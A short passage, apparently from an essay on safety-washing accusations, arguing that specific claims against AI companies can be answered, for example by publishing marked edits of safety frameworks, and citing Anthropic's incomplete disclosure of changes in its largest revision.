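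Like the objection about refutability, this one applies mainly to sweeping accusations. If critics treat every safety publication as safety-washing, a company can escape the charge only by publishing nothing, but it can correct a particular false statement or add a missing one. To answer Zhu, for example, a company only has to publish a copy of its new framework with every edit marked. Anthropic has done this for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, where it did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes.
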